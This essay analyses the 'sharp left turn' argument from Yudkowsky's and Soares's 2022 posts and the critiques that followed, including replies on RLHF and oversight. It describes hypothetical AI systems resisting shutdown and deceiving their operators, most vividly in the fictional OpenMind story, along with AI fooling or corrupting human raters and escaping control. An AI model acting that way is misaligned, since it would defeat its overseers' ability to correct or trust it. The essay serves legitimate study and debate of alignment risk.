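# The sharp left turn argument in MIRI's 2022 case against prosaic alignment plans

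## What the two 2022 texts argue

The sharp left turn is a predicted failure in the development of artificial intelligence in which an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training but its good behaviour fails to carry over. Nate Soares named the idea in June 2022, ten days after Eliezer Yudkowsky published most of the reasoning behind it. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, now has an entry on it titled *Sharp Left Turn*.

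Both men worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Soares, a former Google engineer, joined in 2014 and is now its president. They made their case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has remained pessimistic since then, and Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported his view that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

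The two 2022 texts argue against prosaic alignment, the approach most researchers then hoped would make AI safe. An AI is aligned, roughly, if it pursues what its makers want it to pursue. Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of error, called the loss function, and apply gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce that error over a huge number of examples. The range of situations in those examples is the training distribution. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to align AI built with roughly these methods, without first developing a new theory of intelligence. Its best-known tool is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs like those they rate highly.

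Such methods shape a network's behaviour during training, but the behaviour that matters comes afterwards. Their success therefore depends heavily on generalization, which means that what a network has learned carries over to situations unlike those in its training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a network's abilities to carry over (capabilities generalization) much further than its alignment does.

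### Three posts in June and July 2022

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", published on 5 June 2022, gives 43 numbered points on why building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely to kill everyone. An AGI is an AI that can do more or less anything a human mind can. The post has the highest score of any 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum. It never uses the phrase "sharp left turn", but item 21 ends with the argument's central claim: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

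On 15 June Soares published "A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization, and the sharp left turn", which is devoted to that claim. On 12 July he published "On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge", in which he went through more than a dozen approaches and asked whether each one addressed the turn. Much of the July post consists of imaginary dialogues with the researchers behind these approaches, and he warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. In the *July 2022 newsletter*, Bensinger (2022) presented the two June posts together to MIRI's readers.

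"AGI Ruin" exists in two versions, the original forum post and one that MIRI later put on its website. The later version has a new introduction and some new wording, including "pivotal use" where Yudkowsky's definition had said "pivotal act". The critics who replied in the summer of 2022 were answering the forum post.

Neither author lays the argument out step by step from premises to conclusion, and parts of it are scattered across the posts. The argument has five premises when put in order.

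### 1. A useful AI must work far outside safe training

Yudkowsky begins item 10 from the premise that developers cannot teach an AI not to kill people by letting it try, observing the deaths and correcting the network. They have to train the system while it is too weak to do serious harm, and the results then have to hold in a system strong enough to cause such harm. Alignment must therefore survive what he calls "a big distributional shift to dangerous conditions".

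In item 11 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky explains why an AI can't simply be kept to tasks it has practised. He argues that an AI would make a difference only if it could carry out a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Nobody can safely rehearse such an action a million times, and a million failed attempts at inventing nanotechnology, his usual example of work at the required level, would be too expensive. The system's abilities therefore have to reach well past its training, and its alignment has to reach equally far.

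Item 12 adds that becoming more intelligent is itself a change of conditions. A smarter system has more options in the world and probably more ways of thinking, so a fault may not appear at lower levels of intelligence, or may return after a first repair. In item 13, Yudkowsky guesses that a system's tendency to behave well in order to fool its developers is about the median problem in order of appearance. If so, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will first arise after it does, when good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of alignment. He says he is guessing in ignorance, but his point that some problems will first arise after deception does not depend on the exact share.

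### 2. Effective thinking has a simple common core, and reality corrects errors in it

An AI with a false belief about the world makes false predictions, which raise its loss. Gradient descent then changes the network in a way that fits everything else it has learned about prediction. The same happens with a faulty method of forming beliefs. In item 21, Yudkowsky writes that reality "hits back" at such mistakes. The question of what the environment is like has something like a single right answer, and even a crude training process pushes systems towards it.

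In item 22, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work. Humans reached the Moon even though evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that the abilities our ancestors did need already contained this core. Because the core is general, anything that has it can apply it to tasks it never trained on.

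Soares uses the image of a "capabilities well" that draws many different training processes towards the same effective ways of thinking. He argues that varied training tasks all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully because a simple logical structure underlies them. He compares this structure to the laws of arithmetic, which govern what happens when four people pool their bags of apples on a table and two people divide them up. In this view, an AI can become formidable without falling far into the well, just as humans outclass chimpanzees at a vast range of skills without being especially orderly thinkers by any absolute standard.

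### 3. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal

Suppose two goals lead to the same action in every training situation but to different actions elsewhere. A system with either goal gets the same loss, so training cannot distinguish between them. Thinking more clearly doesn't help either, because a clear thinker can pursue either goal. In item 21, Yudkowsky says the choice of goal has "unbounded degrees of freedom". Soares says the well has a "free parameter", which is what the AI is optimizing for.

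The difficulty concerns inner alignment, the match between the goal a trained system pursues and the measure it was trained on. It would remain even if the developers chose exactly the right measure because, according to item 16, training hard on a precise loss function does not make that function the system's goal.

Both texts cite human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, a measure of how well an organism's genes spread through itself and its relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings those drives served fitness well enough. They could not yet have reasoned about genes. Modern humans can, but they still follow the old drives, and they have used their reasoning to make condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Soares observes that clever people are eager for more accurate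 beliefs, while hardly anyone is eager to give up the pleasure of a good meal and eat only as fitness requires. Human evolution is a single case, the only one we know of in Yudkowsky's view, and how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection is much disputed.

### 4. Gains may come fast, and from outside gradient descent

An obvious reply to the third premise is that developers with a good measure can train the system until it is both able and well aimed, because every training step should improve it slightly in both respects. In the July post, Soares credits a version of this reply to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. Soares answers that it assumes all of the system's cognitive gains come from training, and he expects many to come from elsewhere. Most of what modern people can do is stored in culture and textbooks, with very little in their genes. An AI might likewise "snowball" in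 ability through its own learning and reasoning, with nothing along the way to improve its goals.

Soares makes the same objection to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a programme for training a reporter that truthfully says what a model knows. One version of the plan uses the reporter to detect bad intentions so that gradient descent can remove them. Soares doubts that gradient descent can do this easily or quickly if the model's new abilities did not come from gradient descent.

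Yudkowsky treats speed as a separate consideration in item 15. Fast capability gains may break many of the conditions that alignment depended on at about the same time. His model is again human history. By his rough dating, farming arrived 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and it did not immediately separate human behaviour from genetic fitness. That separation came late and quickly, with contraception, other new technology, more self-reflection and a larger role for culture. A developer in the equivalent position would face many new problems at once, with little time to study any of them.

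Soares accepts that the turn could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter, but the turn does not require this. Humans became far more capable than other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds, and the intelligence he has in mind is "general enough to be dangerous".

### 5. Greater ability undermines trained restraints

The earlier premises allow an AI to keep the restraints it learned as harmless habits. The last premise denies this for the most important restraint, corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky holds in item 23 that corrigibility runs counter to reasoning from goals to actions, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if one stays switched on: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical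 description of an agent that would accept shutdown without trying to cause it.

In item 24 he compares corrigibility with another strategy, building an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on full reflection and then letting it act without supervision. He thinks that goal is far too complicated to get right at the first attempt. Corrigibility is a less demanding goal and seems more feasible to him, but still not feasible enough.

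Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown with taking a system that has learned general arithmetic from many sums and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. Arithmetic here stands for the AI's general ability to work out how to achieve things. The training may work on problems close to the training examples. But the system can also calculate 222 + 223, 2 × 222, and 444 − 222, all of which contradict the exception, so the exception survives only while something keeps it separate from the rest of what the system can do. That separation becomes harder to maintain as the system applies its general method more widely, and Yudkowsky expects it to fail on new problems far from the training set.

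Yudkowsky's comparison of accepting shutdown to answering 555 assumes that pursuing goals belongs to the same core as accurate thinking and arrives along with it. The answer 555 is wrong whatever anyone wants, but accepting shutdown is a mistake only for a system that already has a goal that shutdown would frustrate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Soares's post asked why anyone should believe this assumption, since an AI might become a superb scientist well before it consistently pursued goals.

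### The conclusion, and the OpenMind story

If the premises hold, then by default an AI trained with prosaic methods will at some point become able to reshape the world while no longer pursuing the goals its developers intended, and it will resist correction. This conclusion covers only the default outcome, and neither author says that no technique could prevent it. Soares describes a solution as a way to keep the system aligned through the turn or to make it aligned afterwards.

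He uses a fictional company, OpenMind, to show how this would look from inside a laboratory. Its engineers train AI systems in many video games and simulations, and find it easy to make them pursue objectives described in English. They train the systems to let certain characters, marked as operators, remove them from a game. They use other techniques to stop the systems from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, as practice in having a low impact on the world. They also pose moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and the systems learn to answer these as well as they answer any other question. The engineers conclude that alignment was easy and that they were lucky.

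Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it keeps that lesson. But it stops following the lesson about letting operators shut it down, and starts trying to avoid shutdown, by deception if deception is useful. The engineers may have taught both lessons with equal care. Everything else the system learns supports the lesson against wishful thinking, because that lesson makes its thinking more accurate, while accepting shutdown gets in the way of nearly any goal the system might have, and becoming more capable does nothing to preserve it.

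Soares says two older problems follow from this one: directing a capable AI at an objective of one's choosing, and keeping it corrigible. Yudkowsky had long combined them in a puzzle in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Making the copy would take great ability. If the AI succeeded, that would show that someone had managed to direct it, and if it then stopped, that would show that it was corrigible or very well aligned.

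The argument is awkward to test because OpenMind's good results before the turn are part of the prediction. Soares expected AI systems to improve on measures of alignment, which would create a false sense of security. He raised the objection that his view was unfalsifiable, and replied that he was stating in advance which evidence would not change his mind. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change it, and that watching AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn might too. He did not specify the thresholds, so the second test depends on his later judgement.

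### How Yudkowsky and Soares differ

Both men would call an AGI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and neither thinks alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky supposes that humanity could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if it had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple methods that work. The two men disagree about what makes the present situation so bad.

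Yudkowsky argues in item 3 that developers must succeed on the first critical try, the first time they run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. "This is where practically all of the real lethality comes from", he writes. He thinks people would work out which ideas were sound if they had unlimited attempts and a century to make them.

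Yudkowsky also argues in item 4 that waiting is not an option, because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms spreads. He expects five more groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. One careful laboratory that builds only weak, safe systems would not stop the others, so he concludes that someone must use a powerful AI to do so, which he calls a pivotal act. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. He does not advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required, so that people with a proposal can ask whether it would align a system that strong. In item 7, he denies that any weaker and safer act would be enough.

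Soares accepts much of this, including the need to master general intelligence before having much chance to work with it, but writes that this "alone is not enough to undermine my hope". He regards alignment as a normal scientific problem, perhaps a little harder than physics in some ways and easier in others. He worries that the problem is being neglected. Most of the approaches he reviewed in July seem to him to assume it away or hope to avoid it, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed". He calls solving the generalization problem "necessary but not sufficient", and endorses work on other real problems alongside it.

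Soares and Yudkowsky differed on what more researchers could achieve. Soares wrote that if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent programmes, each aimed at the central problem, he would begin to think the odds favourable, even while doubting every individual programme. Yudkowsky thought the field as it stood could not solve the problems. He wrote in item 38 that if it were given a billion dollars, "it would produce mostly noise".

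## Whether capabilities must generalize further than alignment

Few of the researchers who answered Yudkowsky and Soares in 2022 rejected the whole argument. Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, replied in June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that an AI will learn how the world works and the consequences of its actions more robustly than it learns a habit like "generally being nice", and that training an AI on a reward does not generally make it want that reward. These points cover much of the case, but Christiano disagreed about how suddenly a gap between ability and alignment would appear and how much researchers could learn before it became dangerous.

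### Human evolution as evidence

Both 2022 texts rely on the historical case of humans, who kept their old drives and invented contraception. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expected readers to object that gradient descent is a different kind of process, for instance because it has less of an information bottleneck. (Natural selection can pass on what it has found only through a genome, while gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly.) He replied that such readers give great weight to cases where no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little to the one case where it did. In the human case, alignment broke after the intelligence had become general.

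Human evolution can prove that capabilities can generalize further than alignment, but how likely it makes the same outcome in AI depends on how closely AI training resembles natural selection. Christiano thought the resemblance was weak because people can deliberately shape a machine's training. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, discounted the case for a similar reason in a comment on Soares's July post, saying that natural selection involved no attempt to make anyone care about genetic fitness.

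Christiano proposed animal breeding as a better comparison. He thought that if breeders had selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility, the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. His version still ends in a breakdown, but late enough for AI to have done a lot of useful work first, including work on alignment. He called his conclusion "much more tentative" than Yudkowsky's, and it depends on the breeders being able to tell real friendliness from feigned friendliness.

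Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, went further in a comment under the same post. He pointed out that evolution did not set anyone's goals directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and the reward circuitry that makes some experiences pleasant and others painful, and each person's values then formed over a lifetime. Once you know how a particular person learns, what they find rewarding and where they grew up, you can learn nothing more about their goals by studying evolution. Pope therefore compared training an AI with one person's learning. Human learning also provides billions of examples, whereas the human species evolved only once. By his rough estimate, about 66% of the evidence about how training shapes goals should come from human learning, 4% from evolution, and the other 30% from sources such as economics, microbial ecology, game theory and existing results in machine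 learning.

Pope gave the example of a person who grew up with dogs and showed affection for them. If that person gained enormous power over the future, they would be very unlikely to erase dogs from it. Pope argued that greater ability does not by itself replace a person's values with alien ones, though he granted that many people would damage themselves through reckless self-modification if they had the chance.

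One commenter replied that loving dogs is not a basic goal for most people, and that under enough pressure they would drop it for whatever they wanted more deeply. Another defended Pope by substituting love of family, and argued that most people would refuse to press a button that killed everyone else and drove their own reward circuitry to its maximum. This defence helps Pope by suggesting that values, once formed, can survive a great increase in power. But it also hurts his case, because if people do not come to want what their reward circuitry measures, an AI may not come to want what its training measures, which is item 16 of Yudkowsky's list. Pope could reply that people's considered values still have a lot in common with what they have found rewarding, but developers would need the match to be close enough to predict.

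The other half of the analogy concerns how fast human abilities grew. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the cause of that speed does not apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die because their genes don't record it. Human culture let people keep and pass on what they had learned, so abilities that had been lost in every generation began to accumulate. Gradient descent has no such loss to eliminate, since it stores what a model learns in the model's own weights. On this account, the human leap was a one-time gain from removing a restriction that AI never had.

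Pope concluded that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI development, even as an illustration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, called this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Mowshowitz seems right that the conclusion goes too far, although Pope's explanation weakens the inference from a fast human take-off to a fast AI one. That explanation does not affect the observation that people's drives stayed much the same while their options changed.

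### One large step or many small ones

Yudkowsky's first premise was that alignment achieved in safe conditions must carry over to dangerous ones. Christiano replied that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a single big transfer from low intelligence to high, since developers can keep training the system as it gradually becomes more capable.

A member of DeepMind's alignment team made the same objection to item 10, asking why anyone would rely on generalization when developers could train for what they want directly in the dangerous conditions. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports the remark, along with other views that Victoria Krakovna collected from eight colleagues that August and published without names. The ratings can be hard to interpret because respondents often agreed with a statement as written but doubted that it implied much about the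 risk, and the survey had only one scale for both judgements.

Training in dangerous conditions works only if the trainers can recognise a bad result and survive it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky conflated two claims. He accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding networks that they could not yet meet. They can even use weaker systems to study deception, which Yudkowsky expects to hide later problems. Christiano did think the institutional problem was "vastly harder" because companies can build AGI without first solving alignment.

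Yudkowsky later said that he does not consider the problem purely theoretical, but he thinks predicting how a dangerous system will behave remains far too hard even after some safe attempts with weaker systems. The two men therefore disagree about how useful those attempts are, and neither offered a way to measure it.

### Whether there is a single core of good thinking

Shah restated Soares's view as two claims. The first is that capabilities have roughly one natural structure, which nearly any AGI will have if its builders lack a deep understanding of intelligence. The second is that a system in training will therefore go from having everything muddled together to having clean capabilities and muddled alignment. Shah did not expect this to happen, but he agreed that if it did, his own approaches would not help much unless they succeeded wildly.

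Shah was more hopeful about a weaker version of the first claim, in which capabilities can take many forms and the dangerous one is only the default. In the dangerous form, the AI judges every action by how well it serves some fixed goal. He found it "pretty plausible" that stronger oversight during training would change which form the capabilities take. If so, developers could influence how an AI thinks as well as what it aims at, and Soares's image of capabilities as a single well would be misleading.

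Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave Soares's view a tentative credence of about 20% and considered many other possibilities plausible. He objected to Soares's confidence more than to his worry. He was also unsure how far past human level a turn would come by default, so he suspected there was more leeway than Soares thought. He still said he wanted more people to work on scenarios in which the problem is hard.

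Krakovna's respondents split along similar lines. Two of the most controversial claims in the survey were that capabilities generalize further than alignment (item 21) and that a simple core exists for intelligence but not for alignment (item 22). One respondent mostly agreed with item 22 but thought "help this agent" looked like a fairly simple core for alignment. Another thought alignment might be an attractor for some systems, meaning a state they tend to return to. A respondent who mostly agreed with item 21 was somewhat hopeful because people manage to extend their own values to new situations.

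Item 15, on fast gains, was also controversial. One respondent expected AI development and the world at large to "get very crazy very fast" after roughly human-level AI, and another said that fast need not mean discontinuous. A third doubted that gains would be fast but agreed that fast gains would break earlier safeguards. Item 16, on inner alignment, was among the items with the most agreement, though one respondent objected that training on most measures does push a system's goals somewhat in the intended direction.

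The team also largely accepted item 23, that corrigibility conflicts with reasoning from goals to actions, though some members thought developers could avoid building systems that reason purely in this way. Christiano had argued that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was not much evidence that the idea is unworkable, because so few people had worked on it. In a later review of the survey, Krakovna observed that the leading language models seemed surprisingly little driven by outcomes, given their ability. This counts against the view that systems pursue goals more as they become more capable, at least for the models of that period.

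### Separating the claims

Much of this disagreement is about different parts of the same prediction. Krakovna's index of her team's work, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), lists another post from the day of the survey, in which she, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong divided the threat into three claims:

- An AI's capabilities will generalize to many domains for which nobody trained it. Two optional additions make this more alarming: that the capabilities will generalize in all domains at once, and that they will do so in an abrupt transition.
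- Alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition.
- Humans will be unable to intervene, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem in time.

They also suggested how it might happen. An AI might write notes to itself or acquire a lasting memory, and so improve without gradient descent. An abrupt change could occur if the AI gained a skill whose absence had been holding back many others. For example, a system that realized it was an AI in training could suddenly use its existing knowledge much better.

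Krakovna later noted that a more general disaster requires only the first and third claims and a weaker form of the second, without the optional additions. Christiano's case for gradual progress is mainly against those additions, and he accepted that only months might pass between AI's first large impact and an unrecognizable world.

### How much the AI learns on its own

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, tried to reconcile the two sides by asking who does the learning. He wrote that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. They produce ideas, reject the incoherent ones, and build on the rest. Byrnes argues that Pope's account of culture covers how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they select and accumulate them. An AI that could do all three without help could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

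He shares Pope's doubts about evolution as an analogy and replaces it with a fictional designer called Ev. She builds the human brain, gives it a learning process and some sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food, and tests the result in Africa 100,000 years ago. She then leaves, and when she returns in 2025 she finds ice cream, video games, birth control pills and drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. Her design has not changed, but people have created situations she never tested, and they keep creating more. Ev is a better analogy for AI developers than natural selection is, because she chose the drives on purpose.

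Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge hold the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly believes that no one should. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to actions well beyond its present ability.

Byrnes thinks this works while humans take part in nearly every step, because they can give feedback on each discovery as it appears. He is much less confident about an AI that runs the whole cycle alone and repeatedly changes its own concepts and options. Developers could supervise more closely than Ev did, and he accepts that this matters. But he expects people to build such an AI eventually, and leans towards pessimism about whether its motives would last.

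A commenter objected that language models improve in modest steps, and that case law, philosophy and millions of personal stories give them a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev's few crude drives. Byrnes answered that people had gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains and no outside help, whereas language models had improved because humans kept retraining them. He thought their smooth progress was therefore little evidence of what happens when an AI does its own open-ended learning, which he did not think the models available when he wrote were doing to any significant degree.

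### What the results of 2026 show

Some researchers told Soares that they would change their minds if language models found ethical questions mysteriously harder than other questions. He replied in July 2022 that his view did not predict this, or much further warning of any kind. That view can therefore be tested mainly at the thresholds of ability he had mentioned in June.

Byrnes wrote that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, though he acknowledged that this might already be out of date. By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

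These results support the claim that capabilities can reach well past the examples in training. They are weaker evidence of a general core, because computers can check many answers in mathematics and programming, and developers have trained models intensively in both. In April 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results, the LessWrong user lc argued in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* that models improve fastest at whatever companies pay to train, with less spillover than Yudkowsky had implied. Commenters disagreed. One said that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that progress in any one field eventually requires training across many.

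The mathematics provides almost no evidence about alignment, since a correct proof looks the same whatever its author wants. Long software tasks are more informative because an agent has many opportunities to depart from its instructions. lc reported that current agents accept changed instructions partway through a job without resisting. A commenter replied that these agents are not yet very coherent, and expected them to become less corrigible as they become more coherent.

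lc concluded that four years of progress had been kinder to Christiano's predictions than to Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in larger projects, and lc thought this described 2026 well. No sharp capability gain had arrived. lc also complained that phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" let Yudkowsky avoid saying when his warnings would apply. Yudkowsky's usual answer, as lc relays it, is that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. Others had predicted the path, lc replied, and had cited their predictions while disagreeing with him.

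A commenter on lc's post recalled that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same commenter said that Christiano, in a recent conversation, gave only a 40% chance to a slow take-off, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. Another commenter argued that the danger could stay near zero for many releases and then rise steeply, even if each model was only slightly more capable than the last.

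By Soares's standard, the absence of a sharp left turn so far should count somewhat against him, and it would count for more if he had named his thresholds. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism he described, because developers still produce most gains by training new models. A closer test would follow a single system that kept learning for months without retraining, and check whether it still behaved well as its knowledge and options grew. The test would also need some way of finding out what the system was trying to do, because a system that had learned to hide its aims would behave well too.

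## The case against training on human feedback

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares judges each plan by how it would point the AI at the intended goal and what would keep it pointed there once its abilities start to generalize. One unnamed person suggested to him that the goal might not need to be precise. This person argued that an AI wouldn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to know that killing everyone is bad, and that it might be enough for the AI to have a low impact and defer to its operators. Soares agreed that some goals are simpler than others, which is partly why corrigibility looks easier to him than a full set of human values. But even with a simple goal, developers would still need a way to give it to an AI and to find out what the AI is aiming at after the sharp left turn.

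Soares made up the answers that most of the researchers in the post give to these questions. He showed only a few of the dialogues to the researchers they depict, because waiting for comments had delayed the post. One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish such a thing. A critic who quotes a researcher's writing can reason carefully about the text even with a mistaken picture of its author. Without quotations, readers can't tell whether the critic is arguing with a stereotype.

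Another commenter replied that checking every dialogue would have been far too much work for such a broad survey. Soares had labelled the dialogues clearly, and anyone he misrepresented could say so in the comments. Several people did, and their corrections are a better guide to the plans than the dialogues he imagined.

### How ratings shape a model

Yudkowsky's list refers to learning from "human feedback", and Soares's post describes people who want to keep training an AI on their objective while being "somewhat clever" about it. Both descriptions cover RLHF, along with many other methods, but neither text mentions RLHF by name.

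RLHF begins with a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts the raters' choice. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This probability is about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two.

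In the last step the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its original behaviour, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike the ones people rated. The reward model lets developers use a limited number of human judgements to score many more answers. But it only predicts what people would prefer, and people sometimes prefer a bad answer.

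### Yudkowsky's objections, applied to ratings

Developers can collect ratings only where a bad answer does no lasting harm, a problem Yudkowsky raises in item 10 of his list. He also thinks collecting ratings could itself be dangerous, because an AI much smarter than humans could probably escape control if people merely looked at its outputs. Developers could instead give the AI a staged chance to overthrow them in a toy setting, and rate it low if it takes the chance. Yudkowsky predicts in item 14 that this would only patch the AI's thinking in places, and that the patches would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

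Yudkowsky argues in item 16 that even if developers could collect perfect ratings everywhere, training on a measure would not make that measure the AI's goal. A model that learns to write answers people like might want their approval, want to be useful to them, or want something else that happened to go along with approval during training. RLHF rewards all of these equally if they produce the same answers. In item 17 he adds that developers can only score a system's outputs and have no general way to put a particular goal into it or check that the goal is there.

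Real ratings are also unreliable. An answer may get a high rating because it is good or because it deceives the rater, and a capable AI could also earn high ratings by corrupting or replacing the raters (item 18). Raters make systematic errors too (item 20). These don't cancel out over many ratings as random errors tend to, so a reward model that predicts ratings accurately has to learn them. For example, if raters tend to prefer confident answers, a confident wrong answer will score better than it should.

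In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that an AI trained on human ratings won't adopt high ratings as its goal and will instead have some other goal that nobody chose. In item 18, he argues that the training would fail even if the AI did adopt that goal perfectly, because once it is powerful enough, the surest way to get high ratings is to take control of whatever produces them.

### Which objections need a sharp left turn

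An AI can fool its raters whenever they can't check its work, no matter how slowly its capabilities grew. A researcher who works on ELK made a similar point in a comment on Soares's post, arguing that developers can currently make an AI powerful only by rewarding behaviour that implies it should disempower humans. Training would therefore end in catastrophe even if capabilities rose smoothly.

Item 16 doesn't depend on a sharp left turn either, although a wrong goal does harm only when it leads to different actions from the right one. Item 10, the difficulty about safe conditions, depends more on speed. If abilities rise suddenly, developers have no time to collect new ratings at the new level. If they rise gradually, developers can keep rating as the system improves, as Christiano argued in 2022, but this helps only while raters can still tell good work from bad. Slow progress therefore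 weakens item 10 much more than items 18 and 20.

Soares predicts that a system that has behaved well for a long time will stop doing so as its abilities spread, and this is the part of the case that depends on a sharp left turn. His exchanges with other researchers are mostly about this prediction, and several of them do not discuss the quality of the human ratings.

### Vivek Hebbar: training teaches both ability and goals

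Hebbar assumed that developers could correctly judge the consequences of any action, and argued that enough training would then make an AI both capable and aligned. Soares answered that many of the AI's gains would come from outside training. He also complained that Hebbar had disputed that the problem existed without proposing a solution. He was willing to hear that argument, but he didn't count it as a plan.

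One commenter sided with Hebbar, while agreeing that good training signals would offer little comfort once an AI was learning through some other process whose aim nobody understood. The commenter thought Soares was making the problem much harder by assuming that developers would at some point stop teaching models through gradient descent and let them learn on the job instead. Another commenter argued that if Soares is wrong, and an AI starts to plan towards goals while most of its gains still come from gradient descent, developers have more chance to steer it.

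Most large gains so far have come from training new models, which supports Hebbar's argument. But he assumed a perfect measure, which human raters don't provide, so his argument isn't enough to defend RLHF.

### Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo: careful training and stronger oversight

Soares represented Shah and Ngo with a single imaginary spokesman, whom he called "fairly straw". The spokesman says that a little cleverness in exposing bad behaviour to gradient descent might be enough, or that an unexpected idea might make the problem easy. When Soares asks for specifics, the spokesman proposes to train the AI with inner alignment in mind and hope for the best. Soares answers that this doesn't begin to address a process that pulls capabilities, but not alignment, towards a common form. He proposed that each side list the training methods it had in mind. He would then explain why each method on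 the other list would fail, or find one that surprised him.

In a comment on the post, Shah summarized his plan as strengthening oversight as much as possible so that it detects problems in an AI during training. Overseers would examine the AI's reasoning as well as its results. Shah did not usually work on the sharp left turn and defended this as the right choice, though he was worried about AI.

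Shah's plan is a better answer to Yudkowsky's points about raters than to Soares's point about the sharp left turn. An overseer who can follow how an AI reached its answer is harder to fool than one who sees only the answer. But Shah's one-sentence summary doesn't settle whether overseers can follow the reasoning of a system much smarter than they are.

Soares guessed that his critics were relying on small, clever ideas that he could already see would fail. Ngo, who shared Soares's worry but not his confidence, replied that unexpected ideas are by definition the ones Soares hadn't considered. Ngo admitted that this made his position hard to refute and probably frustrating to hear, but he didn't think it gave anyone a reason to relax. He had recently written a post listing research directions and explaining why he didn't expect them to work if the problem turned out to be hard.

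Neither Shah nor Ngo claimed to have a method that passes Soares's test. Shah thought the test described an unlikely future, and Ngo thought it described one of several plausible futures.

### Evan Hubinger: finding and sharing a good training method

Soares based his dialogue with alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on a private conversation. The imaginary Hubinger says that current methods make it hard to separate an AI's values from its capabilities and from the way it was trained. He concludes that researchers need to find and publish one training method that produces capable, aligned AI. He says others would adopt it, since nobody is trying to build a misaligned AI.

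Soares thought this made the task harder. Researchers would need a method that couldn't produce a capable AI without also aligning it, and they would then have to persuade everyone to use it. He also doubted that values and capabilities would stay linked after the turn just because they are linked in current systems. He conceded that he might not understand the proposal and that he had trouble finding plans in Hubinger's writing.

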